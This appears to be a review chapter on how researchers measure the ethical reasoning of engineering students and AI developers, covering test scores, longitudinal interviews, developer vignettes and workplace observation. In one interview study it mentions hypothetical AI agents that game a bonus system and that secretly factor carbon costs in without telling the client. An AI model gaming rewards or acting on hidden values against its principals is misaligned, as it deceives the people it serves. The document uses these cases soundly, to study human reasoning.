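Suppose the engineers vote to delay the skin-lesion tool in both January and December. In January they write that the tool might damage the company's reputation. In December they weigh the risks to patients with darker skin against the harm of a four-month wait. The vote is the same, but their reasoning seems to have improved. Researchers can use a follow-up interview to check whether the engineers have just learned better phrases.

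An engineer may change her choice because her beliefs about the facts have changed, even if her values and the quality of her argument have not. She may first want to wait "because patients' safety comes first" and later want to release the tool for the same reason. Perhaps she now thinks clinic staff miss more cancers than the tool does, or no longer trusts the company's promise to run more tests. The researcher should ask what she thinks would happen under each option before calling the new choice progress or decline.

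Engineers who notice more problems but feel less confident may be improving. If the share who point out the unequal error rates in the release note rises from 30 to 60 percent while the group's average confidence falls from 6 to 5, they may have learned how easily they could miss something. A then-test can help check this. But they may instead have become anxious and started objecting to everything, which you could check with a neutral version of the release note.

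Improvement that appears only on practised scenarios suggests narrow learning. After a workshop on medical images, engineers might write much better answers about the skin-lesion tool but no better ones about software that ranks job applicants. Coaching for cognitive tests has a similar effect. According to Sommer and Arendasy, it raises scores by 0.33 to 0.64 standard deviations, but the gains don't carry over to broader abilities. A company that makes only medical imaging tools might be satisfied with narrow gains, provided they also appear on new medical cases. To find out how far the gains extend, the researcher has to keep at least one medical scenario and one from another field out of the training, then give both to the trained engineers and a comparison group.

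## What has happened to scores over months and years

Most researchers who have tested engineering students more than once have done so at the start and end of a single course. A few have followed students for two to four years. In these longer studies, average scores rose a little, fell a little or stayed the same, depending on the test. Interviews with some of the students, however, seemed to show much larger changes.

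### Gains after a single course

A semester of ethics sometimes raises scores. In a 1998 study by Self and Ellison, two groups of students did significantly better on the original Defining Issues Test after a course on ethical and social issues in engineering (cited in Howland, Claussen and colleagues, 2022, *Influences on U.S. undergraduate engineering students' perceptions of ethics and social responsibility*). The students Clancy and Zhu tested in Shanghai also scored higher on the ESIT after their course. But Drake and colleagues found in 2005 that neither a short module nor a full ethics course improved DIT-2 scores. More recently, Moos and colleagues gave the EERI to students in a one-semester course with substantial ethics content and found no significant growth.

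Results can differ between tests even within one study. *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) describes a graduate engineering class in which Hess and colleagues taught reflexive principlism, the four-principle framework. The students' EERI scores rose, but their DIT-2 scores didn't. This fits Davis's point that a test that resembles what a class has practised is more likely to detect learning. But the students in Moos's course also took the EERI, so an engineering test doesn't guarantee a gain.

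Chance could produce much of this disagreement. Rest's group reported an average *d* of 0.41 for courses built on discussing dilemmas, which is about 6 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. For a class of 30, the margin of error can be as large as 7 points. Across ten such classes, some researchers would report success and others failure, even if all the courses worked equally well.

Some gains may also be short-lived. Loui found in 2006 that DIT-2 scores rose modestly after students watched a video about an engineering dilemma and discussed it. Scores elsewhere did not change over a whole semester, so part of the gain from this one case probably comes from having ethics fresh in mind. The 2022 paper by Howland and colleagues cites research in business and medical education in which the effects of ethics teaching often faded.

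### The EERI at the start and end of a degree

After the disappointing one-semester result, Wagner and colleagues wondered whether students needed more time. For *The Challenges of Assessing In-the-Moment Ethical Decision-Making*, they assigned the EERI as required homework to engineering students at a public research university in the northeastern United States in spring 2020, during their first year, and again in spring 2023, during their fourth. They analysed results from the 178 students who completed it both times without rushing.

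All of these students had some ethics teaching in a shared first-year course and took a final-year design course that covered the ethical and social effects of their decisions. What they learned in between varied by discipline. The study had no comparison group, and nearly half the participants studied mechanical engineering. Computer science students didn't take part because they have a different first-year course, and only five participants studied computer engineering, so the study is weak evidence about future AI developers.

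| Score | First year | Fourth year | Average change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 60.62 | 57.24 | −3.38 | −6.14 to −0.61 |
| N2 | 57.49 | 58.08 | +0.59 | −1.97 to 3.15 |

The fall in P was statistically significant (*p* = 0.017) and would remain so after correcting for testing two scores. The change in N2 was not significant (*p* = 0.65).

The fall in P was also small (*d* = −0.18). The EERI has 60 ranking points, so 3.38 percent is about two points. A student would lose two points by moving one postconventional item from first place to third in one of the six scenarios and ranking an item about rules or self-interest first instead.

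Individual students changed much more than the average did. Wagner and colleagues don't report how closely students' two P scores were correlated, but anyone can work it out from the published standard deviations:

$$r = \frac{SD_1^2 + SD_2^2 - SD_{\text{change}}^2}{2 \times SD_1 \times SD_2} = \frac{17.59^2 + 19.37^2 - 18.71^2}{2 \times 17.59 \times 19.37} \approx 0.49$$

The same calculation gives 0.52 for N2. With a correlation of 0.49, we would expect a student who began at 78 to score about 67 three years later, and one who began at 43 to score about 48. Someone who looked only at the students with the highest first-year scores would therefore see a steep decline, mostly because of regression to the mean.

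A correlation as low as 0.49 could come from measurement error, real change or both. If the EERI's reliability is 0.7, the correlation between students' true scores would be about 0.49/0.7 = 0.70, and a fair number of students would really have moved up or down relative to their classmates. If the reliability is only 0.5, error alone could explain nearly all of the movement.

The changes roughly followed a normal curve, so we can also estimate how many students changed by more than error would explain. With a reliability of 0.7, about 19 of the 178 would have fallen by more than the 27 points needed for a reliable change, and about 10 would have risen by that much. Error alone would produce four or five in each direction. Some students probably did come to reason quite differently, but some scores rose while others fell, so the average hardly changed.

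### What a falling P and a flat N2 imply

N2 combines P with a measure of how far a person rates postconventional items above self-interested ones. If P fell and N2 didn't, that second measure must have risen.

Suppose a student's P drops from 6.0 to 5.7 points per scenario, which is about the average drop, while her raw N2 total stays at 9.5. The table uses invented ratings to show three ways this could happen.

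| | First year | Self-interest rated lower | Principles rated higher | Ratings closer together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P points per scenario | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Average rating, postconventional items | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.32 | 4.2 |
| Average rating, self-interested items | 2.8 | 2.68 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation of these ratings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.105 |
| Ratings half | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
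| Raw total | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Wagner and colleagues infer that students' self-centred thinking diminished, which is possible. But the students may instead have rated universal principles slightly higher, which would be hard to reconcile with a loss of idealism, or they may have used less of the rating scale. In each case, a change of about a tenth of a rating point would be enough to explain the result. The average ratings for each type of item would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include them.

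### Were the students maturing?

Wagner and colleagues suggest that the students became less naive. A first-year student may choose whatever sounds noblest, while a fourth-year student who has worked on real projects knows that clients, budgets and standards matter too. The researchers acknowledge that this is speculation.

A fall in P scores could reflect maturity, but that explanation reverses the score's usual meaning, since people who use the EERI normally treat a higher P score as better reasoning. If we count a rise as moral development and a fall as maturity, no result could be evidence against the programme.

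If students had learned to respect professional standards, the lost ranking points would have gone to items about rules. N2 could then have stayed flat, because the half of it based on ratings leaves those items out. If students had become more selfish, they would probably have both rated and ranked self-interested items higher, and N2 would have fallen. The flat N2 is therefore some evidence against growing selfishness, and a shift from principles to rules seems the most likely explanation. The share of ranking points given to rules would show whether that shift happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

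Another possible explanation is that fourth-year students, about to graduate, may not have put much effort into a homework assignment. If a third of the items are postconventional, someone who ranks them at random will average a P score of about 33. If only about 22 of the 178 students had done this in their fourth year, that would have been enough to produce the entire fall. But random ratings would also have brought the second part of those students' N2 scores close to zero, so the average N2 should have fallen too. Carelessness therefore doesn't explain the results very well by itself.

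The pandemic may have affected the first scores, because students took that test in the semester when American campuses closed. They may have been thinking more than usual about the public good, or they may have been too distracted to think about it. Testing students in another subject on the same dates would have helped to separate the effects of an engineering degree from those of the period. Practice is a less likely explanation for the fall in average scores, because it usually raises scores. Regression to the mean is also unlikely, because the students were not chosen for high scores.

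Wagner and colleagues conclude that researchers should also collect students' reasoning in other forms. They are developing a story-based game, *Mars: An Ethical Expedition*, and plan to have players explain their key decisions in their own words. These explanations could help show why P fell. But the researchers also want the game to teach ethical reasoning, which would make it awkward to use as a repeated test, because students who reason better the second time may have learned to do so from the game.

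### Better reasoning and more cheating

A larger study, *Two Years Later* (Harding, Carpenter and Finelli, 2013), found a clear rise in the scores of 450 engineering students from 16 American institutions. Nearly all were in their first or second year when they took the DIT-2 in early 2010, and nearly all were in their third or fourth when they retook it in early 2012. Their average N2 score rose from 32.98 to 38.18 (*d* = 0.36). They began at about the national average for third-year students and finished two points above the average for fourth-year students.

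The students also answered five questions about professional ethics like those on the Fundamentals of Engineering exam, an early step towards an American engineering licence. On average, they got 2.94 right the first time and 3.02 the second, which is not a significant difference. The share who admitted cheating at least once rose by 14 percentage points to 64.9 percent, and the share who volunteered rose from 50.1 to 61.1 percent.

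This is a useful warning against treating a higher score as a sign of better behaviour, but the rise in cheating may be less dramatic than it looks. The paper describes the measure both as cheating at least once in college and as cheating at least once during the academic year. If students reported on their whole time in college, the shares who had cheated and who had volunteered were both almost bound to rise, because students had had two more years to do either.

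Harding and colleagues can't tell whether teaching caused the rise in N2. On average, students reported only two more ethics experiences over the two years, mostly presentations in advanced engineering courses. Moral reasoning also tends to develop during college without any ethics teaching. The researchers don't report whether the students who came back started with higher scores than those who didn't.

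The choice of test may explain why N2 rose in this study but not in Wagner's, since education seems to raise scores on the DIT-2 more reliably than on tests with technical dilemmas. But the two studies also involved different universities and different decades, and Wagner's students had to take the test for a course. To compare the tests fairly, researchers would have to give both tests to the same students each time they measured.

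### Four years at four universities

The two Howland papers come from a project that followed students at Arizona State University, Brigham Young University, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue University. In autumn 2015, 757 first-year students completed a survey. They received another in autumn 2017 and a third in early 2019, and 226 completed all three. These 226 started with about the same average scores as the students who dropped out of the study, which is reassuring, but the two groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure.

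The researchers left out the DIT-2, the ESIT and the EERI because they take too long. They used shorter measures instead, including eight multiple-choice questions about ethical situations at work. The average score on these eight questions rose from 5.57 to 5.91, or about one more correct answer for every three students. The change was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018), but the study had no comparison group.

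Some of the official answers are debatable. In one question, a consulting engineer discovers that a planned paper plant could contaminate groundwater more severely than expected, and her client tells her not to mention this to the county commission. According to the answer key, she should end her contract. A student who would tell the commission anyway gets no point, although many people would think that the better choice. A higher score may therefore mean only that students have learned which answer the profession expects.

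Students' willingness to excuse bad behaviour, which researchers call moral disengagement, did not change significantly. Researchers measured it with 24 statements such as "Insults don't really hurt anyone." On a scale from 24 to 120, the average was 48.7 in the first year and 48.4 in the last. By the last year, more students disagreed that an engineer's first duty is to the employer.

An earlier study by Cech found that engineering students became less concerned with public welfare during college. Among her 326 students, average social concern fell from 2.94 to 2.74 on a four-point scale. Howland and colleagues used four very similar items, and the average barely changed, from 2.97 to 2.95. They also found that promoting racial understanding became more important to students, and they point out that the 2016 election and a national debate about race happened during the study. If concern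 for the public was declining for other reasons, these events might have hidden the decline.

In the 2022 paper, Howland and colleagues looked at whether experiences such as internships, volunteering and formal ethics teaching changed students. The 94 students who had taken an ethics workshop or course valued social and political involvement more than the 127 who had not, but this difference existed at the start and didn't grow. The researchers conclude that students mostly choose experiences that fit the values they already have. A researcher who had tested only final-year students might have credited the ethics courses with a difference that existed before anyone took them.

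Three experiences seemed to matter. For instance, moral disengagement fell by 2.7 points among students who took a service-learning course, in which they work on projects for a community, but didn't change significantly among the others. There were four such significant results. But the researchers compared 15 experiences on six scores, and chance alone would produce four or five significant results in 90 comparisons at the usual threshold. The service-learning finding is worth testing again, but it doesn't yet justify redesigning a degree.

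### What the interviews found

The same project interviewed 33 of the students in their first and fourth years. In *Using Reflexive Principlism to Investigate Longitudinal Changes in Engineering Students’ Perceptions*, Claussen, Stepback and colleagues (2024) coded these interviews for four ethical principles and for how students used them.

| Clearly present in the interview | First year (of 33) | Fourth year (of 33) |
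|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 27 | 26 |
| Doing good | 17 | 21 |
| Respecting people's own decisions | 2 | 10 |
| Justice | 4 | 11 |
| Making a principle specific enough to act on | 6 | 20 |
| Balancing conflicting principles | 10 | 26 |

One student, Beatrice, illustrates the change. In her first year, when an interviewer asked how engineers balance their duties to the public and to their employers, she said she wasn't sure. Three years later, after an internship in structural engineering, she described a builder who had installed a beam of the wrong size in a nearly finished house. The beam failed the firm's cautious calculations by perhaps 3 percent. Replacing it would cost the client a lot and might not make anyone safer, and she asked, "Where do we draw that line ethically?"

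Not everyone became more thoughtful about doing good. A student called Charlie said in his first year that engineers should make life better for everyone. In his fourth year, after an internship making missile parts, he said, "For me it was just another engineering job."

*Exploring Perceptions of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Engineering Students and Professionals* (Jesiek, Claussen and colleagues, 2022) describes a gap between what interviews can detect and what "relatively coarse survey measures" can. This is partly right, since no multiple-choice question in the survey would have let Beatrice talk about the beam. But the surveys didn't measure balancing at all, so they can't really have missed a change in it. A fairer comparison would give the same students the EERI and an interview about the same scenarios.

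The interviews may also exaggerate the change, both because the coders knew which one came first and because the questions differed. Claussen, Howland and colleagues report in *Longitudinal Qualitative Case Study of One Engineering Student's Perceptions of Ethics* that the fourth-year interview had an additional section about ethical situations students had experienced, which gave them another chance to describe a conflict and explain how they weighed it. Many had also worked as interns by then, so they had more conflicts to describe.

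These problems probably don't fully explain a rise from 10 students to 26, but they make its size hard to trust. To check, researchers could recode the transcripts without the new section. They could also ask every student about the same unfamiliar case, so that those with more work experience wouldn't find it easier to think of an example.

### One student becomes more practical

The case study follows one of the 33 students, whom the researchers call Corvin. His story is a good test of whether declining idealism means maturity, because he seems to have matured in some ways but not others.

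Corvin arrived at the Colorado School of Mines wanting "to change the world." He rated 11 of 12 social and political activities as important, which put him in the 90th percentile. By his final year, he rated only seven as important and was in the 50th. His moral disengagement score rose from the 10th percentile to the 40th. As a first-year student, he thought an engineer should put the public first even at the cost of a job, because another job would come along. As a senior, he also felt loyalty to his employer.

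But some of his views became more demanding. In his first year, he thought engineers and users shared responsibility when someone misused a product. In his last, he thought engineers should ask many colleagues how people might misuse a design and try to reduce the risk. After an internship with an oil and gas company, he felt partly responsible for climate change and didn't want to stay in the industry.

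If Corvin had taken the EERI, his P score might have fallen, either because he cared less about the public or because he had learned how companies manage risk. A researcher would have had to hear him explain his choices to know which. Even then, his case wouldn't show how students usually change. The researchers picked him partly because his first interview was unusually sophisticated, and a student who starts near the top of a scale will probably move towards the middle.

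Corvin also misremembered why he had gone into engineering. As a senior, he said he had chosen it because he liked making things and knew it paid well, not to make the world better. The recording from his first year contradicts this. A then-test, which asks people to rate their earlier selves, would have relied on the same faulty memory.

More than two thirds of the 33 seniors described learning about ethics from internships, and similar numbers mentioned coursework and family. Jesiek and colleagues have planned a fourth survey and more interviews, now that most of the original students have jobs or are in graduate school. They are also recruiting other early-career engineers to compare industries. The project's 2024 papers still cover only the college years, but Cech followed her students into full-time work and found that their concern for public welfare stayed level or fell slightly.

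### Training about AI

The studies above mostly involved students who began their degrees before modern chatbots existed, and none of their tests were about AI. *Ethics in AI for Higher Education*, a 2026 systematic review, found 25 studies from 2021 to May 2025 on the explicit teaching of AI ethics in higher education. Most of the teaching was in engineering or computer science, took place over a course, and was at least partly online.

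In *Unpacking the role of AI ethics online education*, Usher and Barak (2024) studied an online AI ethics module for science and engineering students, built around explicit teaching and reflection. In a related conference paper, *Ethical Awareness and Problem-Solving Skills in Artificial Intelligence*, they name two outcomes that a course might improve. These need separate tests because a student may improve at only one.

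The large gains that *Ethics Training Agents* reports for group discussions with AI agents are in students' ratings of themselves. Before and after a single session, 45 undergraduates in science and engineering rated statements such as "I can identify possible downstream consequences of technology decisions", so their scores could rise without their having to identify any consequences.

Each group of three students spent about an hour discussing a contact lens that records everything its wearer sees. Three AI participants joined them, one concerned with care for vulnerable people, one with duties and one with practical solutions. A fourth AI ran the discussion. The students first listed the people the lens might affect, then wrote reviews from those people's points of view, and finally discussed problems and solutions.

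The students' comments give good reason to think they learned something. One said that engineering students usually go straight to the problem and the solution, so starting with the people affected felt new. Another wondered whether the AI participant that kept mentioning marginalised people would be satisfied with his answer. If it lasted, that habit would be useful on a real product team.

But the students also complained that the AI participants agreed with them too readily, which made the debate shallow. They directed 59 of their 74 questions to the AI participants, which were less awkward to question, although they rated their fellow students' contributions more highly. A student who practises this way may get better at raising concerns with an AI without getting better at raising them with a colleague.

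The researchers had no comparison group and acknowledge that novelty could explain part of the gain. Students who have just spent an hour talking about ethics with an unusual new system are also likely to say they are more aware of ethics. The students took the second survey right after the discussion, and none of them took it again later.

A better test of the discussion system would keep the self-ratings but add the release note about the skin-lesion tool. Half of the students could join the discussion right away and the other half six months later. Both halves would respond to a release note at the start and to a different one just before the second half's turn. If the first half were then more likely than the second to notice who would be harmed, the hour-long discussion would have taught them something that lasted.

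## What working developers answer, and whether it predicts what they do

Researchers have given ethical scenarios to working software and AI developers far less often than to students, and nearly always only once. These studies record what developers say they would do, but can't show whether the same people would give the same answers a year later. Most also don't compare the answers with what the developers did at work.

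### Eleven decisions and a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional computing society, publishes a code of ethics intended as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether showing people the code changes what they say they would do.

They began by interviewing software engineering researchers about ethical decisions they had made. The interviews suggested that people may not remember such decisions, or may not want to discuss them face to face. The team therefore turned to an online forum where programmers had already described their problems. They sorted 82 posts about ethics into six groups: reporting wrongdoing, collecting user data, intellectual property, code quality, honesty to customers, and managing staff and time. From these they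 wrote 15 vignettes, and they adapted six more from a 1998 study of business students. Nine graduate students tried out all 21, and the researchers kept 11, favoring those on which the students had disagreed.

In the experiment, 63 undergraduates and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. For each vignette, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one that McNamara and colleagues used, a deadline is close and the company doesn't let computers leave the office. The developer can copy the data to a personal drive and work at home, or stay late. Only one student and 11 professionals chose to take the data home.

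About half of the participants saw a short version of the ACM code, with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Seeing the code made no significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals.

This is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. The comparison group had also just read that ethics mattered, so the experiment compared a code with a general reminder, not with no reminder at all. The groups were also small enough, at 49 and 56 professionals, that a gap of up to about 19 percentage points on a single vignette could easily be chance. On one intellectual property vignette, 71 percent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50 percent of the others, but chance alone would produce about one gap of that size in 22 comparisons. A quick look at the code probably doesn't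 change people's answers much, though it could have a modest effect.

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and the nearest evidence comes from another profession. *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* studied 613 American management accountants and found that professional codes did not influence how much wrongdoing they perceived around them or how likely they were to report it. Accountants at companies with their own codes perceived less wrongdoing but were no more likely to report it. Developers may also never consult a code of ethics. When researchers in 2022 asked 40 AI developers in several countries where they had gone, or would go, for help with an ethical problem, most named colleagues or managers and none named a code.

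### Software that cheats a test

One of the 11 vignettes resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Developers had to say whether they would create software that evades a test.

| | Would build it | Unsure | Would not build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw the code | 5 | 1 | 23 |
| Other students | 7 | 3 | 24 |
| Professionals who saw the code | 21 | 1 | 27 |
| Other professionals | 21 | 3 | 32 |

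The published counts label the options only as A and B, but A must be the cheating software. None of the 19 students who recognised the scandal would have cheated, so if B were the cheating software, at least 19 students would have chosen something else, and only 16 did.

Altogether, 12 of the 63 students (19 percent) and 42 of the 105 professionals (40 percent) would have built the software. Among the 44 students who didn't mention the scandal, 27 percent would have built it. The difference between students who mentioned the scandal and those who didn't was significant (*p* = 0.013), and McNamara and colleagues suggest that reminding developers of infamous cases might improve their decisions.

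It might, but the experiment didn't test this, because it didn't remind a randomly chosen group of students of the scandal. Those who remembered it may have been more interested in ethics or may have read more carefully. Students who had just agreed to build the software may also have been reluctant to mention Volkswagen. Only one professional mentioned the case, and it is hard to believe that the other 104 had never heard of it. They had taken part for a survey company and perhaps wrote as little as they could. A better experiment would show a random half of developers a short news story about Volkswagen before the vignette.

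For the same reason, the figures don't show that experience makes developers less ethical. Among people who didn't mention the scandal, 27 percent of students and 40 percent of professionals would have cheated, but the groups are so small that the gap could be due to chance.

### Values on a list and reasons in an interview

Later studies asked specifically about AI. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 175 AI practitioners, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) and a representative sample of 743 people in the United States. Participants chose the five most important values from a list of 12 that included fairness, privacy and human autonomy. They then read short scenarios about AI that predicts disease, screens loan applicants, places advertisements or recommends films. For each scenario, they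 either rated values or said which of two should come first, for example when more accurate predictions would require collecting more sensitive data.

On average, practitioners rated the values as less important than the other groups did. They put fairness first more often than the public did, while the public emphasised safety, privacy and performance. People disagreed most about whether to give up performance for fairness. These differences are a good reason for a company not to assume that its engineers' priorities match its users'. But practitioners may rate the values lower because they know how hard each one is to achieve, rather than because they care less about them.

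A survey like this can't show which values people would have thought of without the list. Roberts and Zarrin wanted to know how practitioners reason, so they used the same 12 values to design the interviews in *From Values to Frameworks*. The 11 practitioners made ten decisions across three scenarios. The first is about an AI sales agent told to make as many sales as possible.

In the first scenario, a customer complains that an AI sales agent has found a way to "beat" the bonus system. The interviewee then learns that the agent pressures buyers with aggressive but legal tactics, and later that it copied these from successful human sellers. A colleague proposes a dial that lets each customer choose how aggressive the agent should be. In the second scenario, an agent that assigns work to field staff turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children, and customers are using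 its recommendations to decide on bonuses and promotions. In the third, a purchasing agent counts the cost of carbon emissions without telling the client. The interviewee answers first as an employee, then as an executive and finally as a citizen.

Most of the practitioners seldom appealed to the 12 values. They talked about law, company policy and business, and Roberts and Zarrin sorted their reasoning into three frameworks. Those who took a customer-centred approach thought the provider should supply a lawful tool and let customers decide how to use it. "You can't put any type of responsibility on the tool", one software engineer said. Those who took a design-centred approach looked for a safeguard, such as having a person approve the agent's suggestions. Ethics-centred reasoning, such as one product manager's comment that "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong", went beyond what the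 law or the company required.

Developers will rank a list of values in a survey, but when an interviewer asks what to do about a pushy sales agent, many will ask what the contract permits. A researcher who used only the list could conclude that fairness guides developers' decisions, when they only ranked it above the other items. The comparison is limited because the interviews covered only 11 people and used different scenarios.

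### Consistent for half an hour

Roberts and Zarrin also found that most people favoured one framework throughout. One product manager used ethics-centred reasoning in eight of the ten decisions. Choosing among three frameworks at random would produce that much consistency only about 1 percent of the time, so hers probably wasn't luck.

But it doesn't show that she would reason the same way next year. She made all ten decisions in one conversation, while in one job, and several of them were about the same story, so she may have been defending her earlier answers. The person labelling the answers can also make them look more consistent, because someone who has labelled the first answer ethics-centred may expect the second to be the same. No second rater checked the labels in *From Values to Frameworks*, and at least one is puzzling. An engineering manager appears as an example of design-centred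 reasoning in one place and as consistently customer-focused in another.

People's jobs might also influence which framework they use. Those in technical roles leaned towards design-centred reasoning, while product and project staff were split between the other two frameworks. Clancy, Luo and colleagues cite a comparable finding from health care in *Two Criticisms of Engineering Ethics Assessment*, where hospital administrators were more willing than doctors to sacrifice one patient so that others could have more resources. A software engineer who becomes a product manager might start to reason like her new colleagues.

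To find out, researchers would have to interview the same people again after a year or two, with new scenarios, and have someone who hasn't seen the first labels assign the second ones. They would also need to allow for chance, because with three equally common frameworks, about four of the 11 would get the same main label twice even if the labels were assigned at random. They could then check whether people who had changed jobs switched frameworks more often than people who hadn't.

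### Designers who have to draw the screen

Some researchers ask designers to make something instead of saying what they would do. In *Rationalizing Dark Patterns*, Nelissen and Funk (2022) had 33 design students and professional designers play junior designers at a fictional agency. Dark patterns are designs that trick people into doing something they didn't intend, such as sharing more data than they wanted to. The participants sketched a screen where users would agree to share their data for each of three start-ups that relied heavily on personal data, and discussed their choices in small groups.

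They had limited awareness of how the law affects such screens. Some easily crossed ethical boundaries, including their own, and justified the result. Chivukula, Brier and Gray (2018), in *Dark intentions or persuasion?*, saw something similar in student designers they interviewed during a design task. The students were sensitive to what users valued, but often went against it to give the client what it wanted.

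A questionnaire might have missed this, because a designer can sincerely say that users should have a free choice and then draw a large green "Agree" button above a small grey "More options". The skin-lesion scenario could include a similar task, in which engineers first write how patients should consent to cloud storage of their photographs and then sketch the consent screen. Raters could check whether refusing takes more taps than agreeing, and whether the "yes" box is already ticked, which a European court has ruled doesn't count as consent. Comparing the sketch with the written answer could reveal a contradiction that neither would show alone.

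The sketch still falls somewhere between a scenario and real work. The clients were fictional, so nobody could lose an account by refusing them, and nobody's data was at risk. Playing a junior designer may also have encouraged people to do as the client asked.

### How well scores predict conduct

The 10 to 15 percent of variance in behaviour that moral judgment explained in the reviews cited by Pappas and Berne corresponds to a correlation *r* of about 0.32 to 0.39. To see how much this helps, suppose you pick two engineers at random and guess that the one with the higher score will behave better. If scores and behaviour both follow a normal curve, the chance that you are right is

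$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

which comes to between 60 and 63 percent. A coin would be right 50 percent of the time. A relationship this strong is worth knowing about when comparing large groups, but it would often mislead someone choosing between two people.

Even this may be too optimistic for engineers. Clancy and colleagues cite a study of cheating among engineering and humanities undergraduates as evidence that ethical reasoning is not associated with ethical behaviour, and two accounting studies in which it was associated with more unethical behaviour. Students in one subject have fairly similar scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect, but that wouldn't explain a negative one.

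They add that professional ethicists, who should be unusually good at ethical reasoning, don't appear to behave better than other people. This is weaker evidence against the value of ethical reasoning than it seems, because ethicists spend much of their time on hard or unusual cases, and most everyday misconduct isn't hard to recognise. An engineer who hides a failed test usually knows she shouldn't. Better reasoning is more likely to help with a decision like the skin-lesion one, where a well-meaning person could get the answer wrong.

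Experiments can also compare an imagined choice with a real one. In 2018, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told participants that five mice would get an electric shock unless the participant gave it to a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that. People who only imagined the situation were about twice as likely to refuse to shock the single mouse as people who faced it. Participants' answers to other hypothetical dilemmas didn't predict what they did, but did predict some of what they thought and felt about the decision.

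The mouse experiment was very different from a product launch, since participants chose between two harms and had no manager or salary to consider. But it shows that imagined choices can fail to predict even how people act on average. People who faced the real choice were more willing to cause harm to prevent a greater one than people who only imagined it, and whether that was better or worse depends on your ethics. So a researcher can't assume that developers overstate their virtue by a fixed amount and subtract it from their answers.

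### Should engineering ethics test behaviour instead?

Clancy and Zhu argued in 2023 that the ultimate goal of engineering ethics education should be ethical behaviour, and Clancy and colleagues restate the argument. Engineers affect the world only through what they do. An engineer gains nothing of value from knowing all about the Ford Pinto if she still designs another car with a dangerous fuel tank, and a team that tests its reactor safely doesn't need to have heard of Chernobyl. Codes of ethics mostly concern conduct, which is what the public cares about. If reasoning doesn't reliably lead to good conduct, tests of reasoning are invalid in the sense that they measure the wrong thing.

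A reviewer of their chapter replied that a test can be valid for the purpose its makers chose, even if someone else thinks they should have chosen a different one. This seems right. The EERI isn't a bad measure of reasoning just because reasoning fails to predict cheating, but it would be invalid to conclude from a high EERI score that someone will behave well. Clancy and colleagues partly accept the point and say they may be using "invalid" in a looser sense.

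Reasoning is arguably also valuable for its own sake. The reactor team may have been lucky, and we can infer little from its good result about what it will do when an instrument gives a strange reading. On the skin-lesion team, the engineer who voted against release because she feared blame behaved as well as her colleague who thought about the patients, but anyone who had to rely on her next vote would want to know her reason. Engineers also have to explain their decisions to colleagues, clients and sometimes courts, and they can't do that well without reasons that other people could accept.

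Clancy and colleagues give another argument for this side when they explain why behaviour is hard to assess. Engineering creates new situations, so people can't always say in advance what the ethical behaviour would be. When there is no agreed answer, good reasoning is much of what a teacher can reasonably ask for. They also accept that reasoning could be necessary for ethical behaviour but not sufficient.

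So the better goal depends on the institution. A university can fairly teach and test reasoning, just as it teaches thermodynamics without tracking how graduates use it. A company that wants fewer harmful products needs to look at what its staff do. Clancy and colleagues propose studying behaviour first in university laboratories and workshops, which have deadlines, budgets and hierarchies like a workplace's but are small enough to observe. For example, a researcher could give students a scenario about inconvenient data and later observe how they treat such data in their own projects.

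### What the workplace adds

According to McNamara and colleagues, software engineers at Volkswagen objected to the cheating software but took their concerns to management, not to the authorities. If they had been asked in a scenario whether they would object, they could have truthfully answered yes. After management heard them and carried on, they either had no next step or decided against taking it.

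A scenario can't make respondents depend on a manager, even if it mentions one. Four of the 40 AI developers interviewed in 2022 had known what they thought was right but been unable to do it, and three of those four had left the team or the company as a result. Another developer said that anyone who breaks the company's rules to report a problem is unlikely to find another job. Someone with savings and a secure right to live in the country can take that risk, while a colleague with the same values and test score may not be able to.

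Pay also affects decisions long before anyone considers reporting a problem. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) examines how computer science students in Canada and the United States make and justify decisions when looking for jobs. These decisions are useful to study because they are real and can cost students money. A student who says in response to a scenario that she would never work on surveillance software may decide differently when her only offer comes from a company that makes it.

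Deadlines matter even when nobody feels any conflict. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that had templates and training for responsible AI. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the section on fairness and completed the part she needed for her immediate task. In the project meetings the researchers watched, the subject came up only once, in passing. Another team filled in its risk assessment after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

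These people might still have done well on a scenario test. Nahar and colleagues later gave 29 practitioners stories about harms from AI systems. Those who got surprising, severe stories relevant to their own work spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who got ordinary ones, and they found more kinds of harm. So people who ignore a template may be able to think of many harms when something gets their attention. Respondents pay attention to a scenario test because they have no other task during the ten minutes it takes.

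The study also suggests that volunteers may not represent everyone else. Many studies of ethics tools attract people who already care about the subject, while Nahar and colleagues sought out people who didn't. A company that invites staff to take an optional ethics test will probably hear mostly from those who are already interested. It could learn more by testing a random sample of staff during paid hours.

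Finally, *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) points out that some decisions, such as whether to develop a product at all, belong to the business and not to individual developers. It would be unfair to count a harmful product as evidence against an engineer who had no say in whether it existed. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, asks separately which ethical concerns people see and how far they feel able to act on them. Studies that compare scenario answers with conduct need to measure both.

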